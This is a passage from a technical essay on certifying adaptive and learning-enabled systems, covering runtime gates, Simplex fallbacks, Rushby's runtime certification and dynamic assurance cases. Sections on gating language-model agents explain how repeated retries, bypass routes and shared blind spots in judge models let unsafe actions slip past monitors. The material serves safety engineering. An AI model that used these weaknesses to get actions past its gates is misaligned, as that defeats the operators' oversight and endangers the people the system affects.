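The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. If a retrained model fails the test in the protocol, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

Neither route is needed for an ordinary mode switch. For example, an infusion pump might have a learned dosing controller and a fixed-rate fallback. If the manufacturer submits both modes, the changeover and the switching logic together, the approval covers them all, and switching to the fixed rate doesn't change the device. A plan that listed "switch to fixed rate" as a future modification would confuse the reviewers and gain nothing. The switch also isn't a substantial modification under the AI Act, whose definition covers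 only changes that the initial assessment did not foresee.

The plans become useful when the set of modes has to change. The manufacturer might expect to move the switching threshold after collecting a year of data, or to replace the learned controller with a compressed version. It could specify in advance the permitted range of thresholds and the fault-injection tests that the updated pump must pass, including tests of the changeovers into and out of the new mode. Without the changeover tests, a better controller could gain approval under a plan even though the old fallback no longer works with it.

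Existing approval processes fit least well when a system creates a new configuration while it runs. The FDA's guidance allows automatic updates, but each must still pass the tests in the protocol, and there is no time to run them while a pump is treating a patient. Avionics that compute a new configuration after a failure have even less time. The developer would have to get approval for the procedure that produces configurations, with limits tight enough that every possible result is acceptable, and then show that the procedure always stays within those limits.

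## When behaviour cannot be listed in advance

A developer who gets approval for a procedure that produces configurations has given up on listing them. Listing can fail for three reasons. There may be more configurations than anyone can examine. The system's inputs and actions may be open-ended, as they are for a program that reads any web page and runs any command. A component may also keep changing after approval. These problems often occur together but have different solutions, so a designer needs to know which ones a system has.

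### Too many configurations

A system of ten components, each of which can be normal, degraded or off, has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, configurations. There are about 3.5 billion possible changeovers between them (59,049 × 59,048). Testing every changeover at one per second would take about 110 years.

Most of these configurations are usually unnecessary, because a system can have far more faults than useful responses. Rushby's *Runtime Certification* (2008) gives the example of a jet engine, which has only four possible responses: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down or discharge its fire extinguisher. A diagnosis only has to be precise enough to choose among them. The designer can therefore certify four responses, however many faults lead to them.

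If the components need separate settings, engineers can still avoid examining every combination. Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, proposes sorting degraded behaviour into levels, with 0 for normal service and higher numbers for worse service. For each component and each level i, engineers prove that if the component's own faults are at level i, and everything it interacts with delivers level i or better, then it also delivers level i or better. Ten components with three levels each need 30 proofs.

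The resulting guarantees are weaker than those from a full examination. If one component drops to level 2, the proofs don't rule out its neighbours dropping to level 2 too, and then their neighbours. The designer also has to rank behaviours that may not have a natural order, such as those of a late planner and an inaccurate one. And the proofs hold only if the computer isolates the components from one another, as partitions do in modular avionics.

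### Certifying limits instead of behaviour

Sorting doesn't help with open-ended inputs, because nobody can predict what a learned planner will do with each one. But an assessor can often specify what the system must never do and certify the parts that enforce this limit. In Simplex, for example, the certificate covers the limit, the monitor and the fallback, but not how well the planner drives within the limit.

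Some requirements can't serve as limits. A monitor can check that something bad hasn't happened, but it can't tell when a requirement that something good eventually happens has been broken, because there is always more time. Rushby points out that adding a deadline solves this. His example is an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers could pump fuel between tanks, and the healthier one was supposed to send the commands. The one judged healthier had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps, and the backup systems didn't take over because the computers never reported that both had failed. Requiring the pumps to run at least once an hour, rather than eventually, gives a monitor a limit it can enforce.

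### Why approving proposals one at a time fails

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines when such a limit holds regardless of what generates the proposals, whether a learned controller, a language-model planner or any other unverified component. A gate admits or rejects the proposals, and a certified fallback takes over when the gate admits none. An action counts as safe if it keeps the system in the recoverable region. The paper is a preprint still marked as a draft, and its results are mathematical rather than experimental.

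Many gates test each proposal separately. Suppose the test wrongly admits an unsafe action with probability α = 5%. If every proposal is unsafe and the generator tries again after each rejection, the chance that at least one of k proposals gets through is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ,

provided that the errors are independent.

| Tries | Errors always coincide | Independent errors | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
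| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

Repeated attempts can get an unsafe path past the gate even when the generator isn't adversarial. For example, a planner might sample ten paths around a pallet, all of them too close to a person. How much the extra attempts raise the risk of accepting one depends on where the gate's errors come from. If one bad lidar reading hides the person, the gate will probably make the same error on all ten paths, so retrying adds little risk. If the gate judges each path from a few random simulations, its errors are more nearly independent and retrying adds a lot.

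A designer who allows at most ten tries could tighten each test to 0.5%, which keeps the total at or below 5% however the errors are related. This doesn't work if the number of tries is unlimited. Wan and colleagues instead have the gate compute the whole set of actions it would admit, and limit the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. They prove that this probability is exactly the highest probability of executing an unsafe action that any generator can reach at that step, however often it retries. If the set contains no unsafe action, the generator can't execute one, and if it does contain one, a sufficiently well-informed generator could pick it.

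### No bypass, and a bound without the generator

This result depends on a no-bypass rule. Only an action from the admitted set may reach the motors, and any other proposal triggers the fallback. The generator must have no other route to the motors and no way to enlarge the set. The gate may safely use the generator's suggestions to narrow the set. But if the gate skips the check whenever the generator reports high confidence, a faulty generator that always reports high confidence can send any action to the motors.

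Over a whole run, the probability of breaking the limit is then at most

Γ + Σεₜ + η,

where the sum covers every step t.

| Symbol | Probability that | Example in the yard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Γ | At some point in the run, the true state is outside the range the gate considers possible | A forklift is nearer than the lidar's error margin allows |
| εₜ | At step t, the gate admits an action that isn't safe for every state in that range | The gate samples a few points along a path and misses the bad one |
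| η | The safety argument made at design time fails | The brakes are weaker than the model assumes |

The bound doesn't depend on the planner, so the developer can retrain or replace the planner, even during a run, without changing the bound, as long as the state estimate, the gate and the fallback stay the same. A worse planner only makes the fallback take over more often. As with Neural Simplex, the bound protects only what the limit covers.

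Small errors at each step add up quickly. A shuttle that makes ten checks a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift, so an εₜ of one in a million would add 0.288 to the bound. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the admitted set with a method that is correct by construction and uses no random sampling, which makes every εₜ zero. The other two terms still have to be very small. If Γ and η are each one in 100,000 per shift, the bound is about 2.5 violations per million hours.

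Γ is also easy to underestimate. If a gate tracks 13 quantities with independent errors, and each has a 95% chance of lying within its error margin, the chance that all 13 do is only 51%.

### When two situations look alike

No gate can make up for missing information. Suppose the lane ahead is either empty or blocked by a matt black forklift that barely shows up on the lidar. Driving on is safe in the empty lane and unsafe in the blocked one. Three numbers describe the gate's problem:

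- ᾱ is the probability that the gate's admitted set contains an unsafe action when the forklift is there.
- β is the probability that the gate refuses to let the shuttle drive on when the lane is empty.
- δ measures how well the gate's data distinguish the two situations. It is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event in the data, so it is 0 if the data look the same and 1 if they never overlap.

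In an empty lane, the gate admits "drive on" with probability 1 − β. With the forklift there, the data differ by at most δ, so the gate still admits it with probability at least 1 − β − δ. That would be an unsafe admission, so ᾱ must be at least this large. Rearranging gives

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

For example, if δ is 0.1 and the designer wants ᾱ to be at most 0.001, then β must be at least 0.899. The shuttle would stay out of about nine in ten empty lanes. If the lidar gets no signal from the forklift, δ stays at 0 no matter how long the shuttle scans the lane.

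The designer can rule out one of the situations in advance, for example by putting reflective tape on every forklift and keeping other vehicles out of the yard. Adding a radar that detects the forklift would also help, because it raises δ. The shuttle could also choose an action that is safe in both situations, such as creeping forward slowly enough for a touch-sensitive bumper to stop it harmlessly. If no such action exists, it has to use the fallback.

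Control theorists already knew that a controller can't treat two situations differently if it can't tell them apart. Wan and colleagues quantify the trade-off for situations that a controller can partly tell apart. The proof is short enough to check by hand, so the paper's draft status matters less than it would for an experiment. A more serious reservation is that Wan and colleagues assume a safe set and a fallback without explaining how to obtain them.

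### Agents without a verified fallback

A vehicle's designer can derive both from the laws of motion. Deriving them is much harder for the designer of a language-model agent, such as the one moving customer records to a new database.

| What the guarantee needs | Yard shuttle | Database agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agreed safe set | Commands that leave room to stop | Clear for "no record lost", unclear for "no customer misled" |
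| A reliable estimate of the state | Lidar with a measured error | Whatever the agent's tools return |
| A verified fallback | Controlled stop | A weaker model, a refusal or a halt |
| One gate | Motor and brake commands | Database commands, emails and payments, each by its own route |

Halting can do damage. If the agent stops after moving half the company's programs to the new database, new orders may go into one database while the invoicing program reads the other. Handing the job to a weaker model doesn't help unless that model can understand the half-finished work, and nobody has proved that it can.

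For some tasks, engineers can create a neutral way to stop. A database transaction either completes fully or changes nothing, and an agent that edits a copy of the files can abandon the copy. The gate then has to check only the final step that makes the changes permanent. An email or a payment is harder to withdraw, so the system could hold it until a person approves it. But if many language-model agents ask for approval at once, the problem of the overloaded robotaxi agents returns.

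A partial safe set is also useful. A company can cap the agent's spending, list the machines it may use and forbid deletions without a backup, and enforce all three rules with software outside the model. The guarantee then covers those rules but not harm that no rule addresses. Rules about single actions can also miss harmful combinations. An agent that may read customer records and send email can leak the records without breaking either rule, so the permitted actions have to depend on what the agent has already done.

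Such an agent also has several routes to the outside world. Wan and colleagues prove their result for a single gate and acknowledge that several gates on separate routes would need new calculations. Agents also routinely retry after a refusal, so a classifier that judges each command separately fails unless its errors mostly coincide across attempts. Using a second language model as the judge doesn't necessarily solve this. Grosvenor and colleagues point out that it often shares the first model's training lineage and blind spots.

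### Proposals and results for physical systems

In two recent papers, general-purpose models do not make the final decision. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for vehicles, drones and robots that use foundation models (large general-purpose models such as language models). They consider such models very hard to verify directly, because the models are so large and nobody can fully specify what they should do.

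Zheng and colleagues propose using the model as an assistant that turns sensor data into an explicit description of the scene, such as a list of objects with positions and uncertainties. Conventional software could then check that description and reason about it. If the model's assumptions fail, it should output "unknown" instead of a guess. A Simplex layer with a verified controller would guard the whole system. They acknowledge that errors in perception carry over into the description.

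Grosvenor and colleagues built GURU, their company's system, and have measured some of it. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and validated physics software decides. The language model translates a person's request into structured instructions and helps people review evidence, but makes no consequential decisions.

| Status | Work on GURU |
| --- | --- |
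| Measured | Airflow simulations of new aircraft shapes converged on a solution in 74 of 100 cases, up from under 1% |
| Measured | Success at operating a visualisation program rose from 55% to 75% |
| Simulated | Coordination of teams of 200 aircraft |
| Planned | A digital twin for controlling a small nuclear reactor, with several parts still research targets |

The measured gains are large, but the company is reporting on its own product. They show that dividing authority this way can make engineering software more useful, but not how often it prevents harm, because a failed airflow simulation mainly wastes computing time. The approach also relies on validated physics. No comparable software can determine whether an email is misleading, so neither paper solves the database agent's problem.

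### Components that change in service

Aviation has long avoided components that keep learning. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) write in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study for NASA, that civil certification rests on the idea that engineers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. An earlier NASA study by Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj (2013), *Final report, regulatory considerations for adaptive systems*, attributes the difficulty of certifying adaptive systems to the test methods in DO-178B and C, which assume software that doesn't adapt. A test shows that a given input produces the required output, but an adaptive controller may respond differently to the same input a month later.

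One form of adaptation, gain scheduling, has nevertheless reached commercial aircraft. Engineers prepare controller settings for different flight conditions, and the computer selects among them as speed and altitude change. This amounts to switching between pre-certified modes, because engineers can test every setting beforehand. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, wrote that controllers that learn in flight had not been deployed commercially, and gave certification as the reason. Sixteen years later, a NASA report on evidence for certifying learned aircraft components still focused mainly on networks that engineers train beforehand and then leave unchanged.

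Under Wan and colleagues' bound, a designer can use a component that changes by keeping it behind a fixed gate. That doesn't help when the gate or the fallback must also adapt. An aircraft that has lost part of a wing, for example, may need a controller that nobody could have prepared. Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, describes the dilemma for software that responds to such emergencies. It must work correctly in rare, unanticipated circumstances and must not cause new malfunctions the rest of the time.

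### Moving part of certification into operation

Rushby's answer is to let the system do part of the checking while it runs. In *Runtime Certification*, he writes the safety argument as a logical statement:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R.

This means requirement R follows if the system has design S and assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold. Engineers can then build a monitor for each assumption the system can check. The shuttle could measure its braking rate at every stop and compare it with the rate used in the proof. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, likewise derive monitoring requirements from the safety argument.

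Some assumptions are impossible to monitor directly. In August 2005, a Boeing 777's motion-sensing unit restarted near Perth with two faulty accelerometers. Its software assumed that at most one could be faulty, and the autopilot began responding to almost random data. Checking that assumption would have required the unit to recognise every faulty accelerometer, which isn't always feasible. Rushby suggests also looking for behaviour that never occurred in testing. Such behaviour may just be a harmless case that the tests missed, so logging it can be better than switching modes.

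An automatic response can do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines flight 903 were struggling to regain control of their Airbus A300 when its displays went blank. The display software was programmed to treat a roll rate above 40 degrees a second as implausible and trigger a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

#### Conditional certificates

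Schneider and Trapp developed conditional safety certificates for systems that connect to one another only once they are in use. On a farm, for example, a baler from one manufacturer may control the speed and steering of a tractor from another, and nobody can test every pairing. For each machine, an assessor approves a certificate that lists what the machine guarantees and what it needs from its surroundings. When the machines connect, software works out which guarantees hold.

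In the yard, a shuttle's certificate might depend on a fixed camera at a loading bay:

| Guarantee | Conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Passes the bay safely at up to 6 m/s | The camera guarantees to report people within 0.2 seconds, and the radio link and lidar work |
| Passes the bay safely at up to 2 m/s | The lidar works |
| Stops before the bay | Positioning and brakes work |

The camera's guarantee may require the bay's lights to be on. If the lights fail, the camera withdraws its guarantee and the shuttle slows down. The assessor doesn't have to examine the shuttle with every model of camera. But manufacturers must agree on exactly what "report people within 0.2 seconds" means, and the certificate must include every condition that matters.

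A faulty camera may also keep reporting that it meets a guarantee when it can't. Rushby suggests relying only on components certified to report their own decline accurately, or comparing several sources. For example, if three sensors each give a range for the same distance, software can calculate a correct range even if one sensor is wrong.

#### Checking one configuration just before using it

Conditional certificates still require someone to list the possible guarantees in advance. In *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby suggests that the system could instead assemble a new configuration and verify it immediately before using it. In the earlier example, it would have to check only one of the 59,049 configurations. Each component would publish a model of its behaviour and of what it needs to operate safely, and a verification program would check that the combination met the requirements.

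Verifying a new configuration is easiest when the system starts up, as with DIANA's choice of a configuration at the gate. After a failure in flight, the verification program would have to finish before the aircraft needed the new configuration. If it couldn't, the aircraft would need an already certified mode to fall back on.

#### Assurance cases that change

A dynamic assurance case is a safety argument that people or software update with evidence from operation. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2020) introduced it as a general framework for autonomous systems with learned components. Calinescu, Weyns and Gerasimou (2018), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, had already proposed a method for software that adjusts itself to changes in workload and failed components. The idea conflicts with a traditional view, described in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*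 (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), that an argument that needs updating after operation was invalid from the start.

That view is right about the old argument but leaves the operator without a next step. The faster shuttle discussed earlier needed 23.0 m of clear road if a forklift might approach at 2 m/s. If its recordings show forklifts travelling at 3 m/s, the distance rises to 26.0 m and the old threshold is no longer safe. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) proposes linking such measurements directly to the safety case to show which claims they weaken.

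The shuttle could respond immediately by switching to a slower mode that the assessor had already accepted. Raising the threshold to 26.0 m would be an update, and so would lowering it if the forklifts later slowed down. It seems reasonable to let software withdraw permissions automatically but require approval before it grants new ones. The designer still has to check that withdrawing a permission is safe in the circumstances, because the reset on flight 903 was also meant as a precaution.

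### Who certifies the runtime assessor?

If a program approves configurations while the system runs, somebody has to certify that program. A mistake in it could affect every configuration it approves. Rushby raises a similar concern about the software that sets up an aircraft's computers, because that software determines the memory, timing and connections of many functions at once.

He replies that certifiers already trust verification tools at design time and could trust the same methods in operation. The task may even be easier then, because the program has to analyse only what can happen from the system's present state. But an engineer who gets a strange result at design time can investigate it or try another tool, while in flight there is nobody to do that and little time.

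Engineers can also analyse the components' models in advance. If the models are accurate and the method that combines them is sound, every configuration it produces will meet the requirements. This moves most of the certification work back to design time, but the assessor still needs evidence that the models match the real machines.

Rushby's most convincing suggestion is to have the program produce each configuration with a proof that a separate program can check. Finding a proof may require large and complicated software, but checking each step is much simpler. The assessor could then concentrate on the small checker and leave the larger program uncertified, as Simplex does with the planner. A wrong proof would fail the check, and the system would use its fallback.

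The checker can't verify that the requirements themselves are right. Rushby wants to move only automated calculations to the running system and describes certification as ultimately a human judgement.
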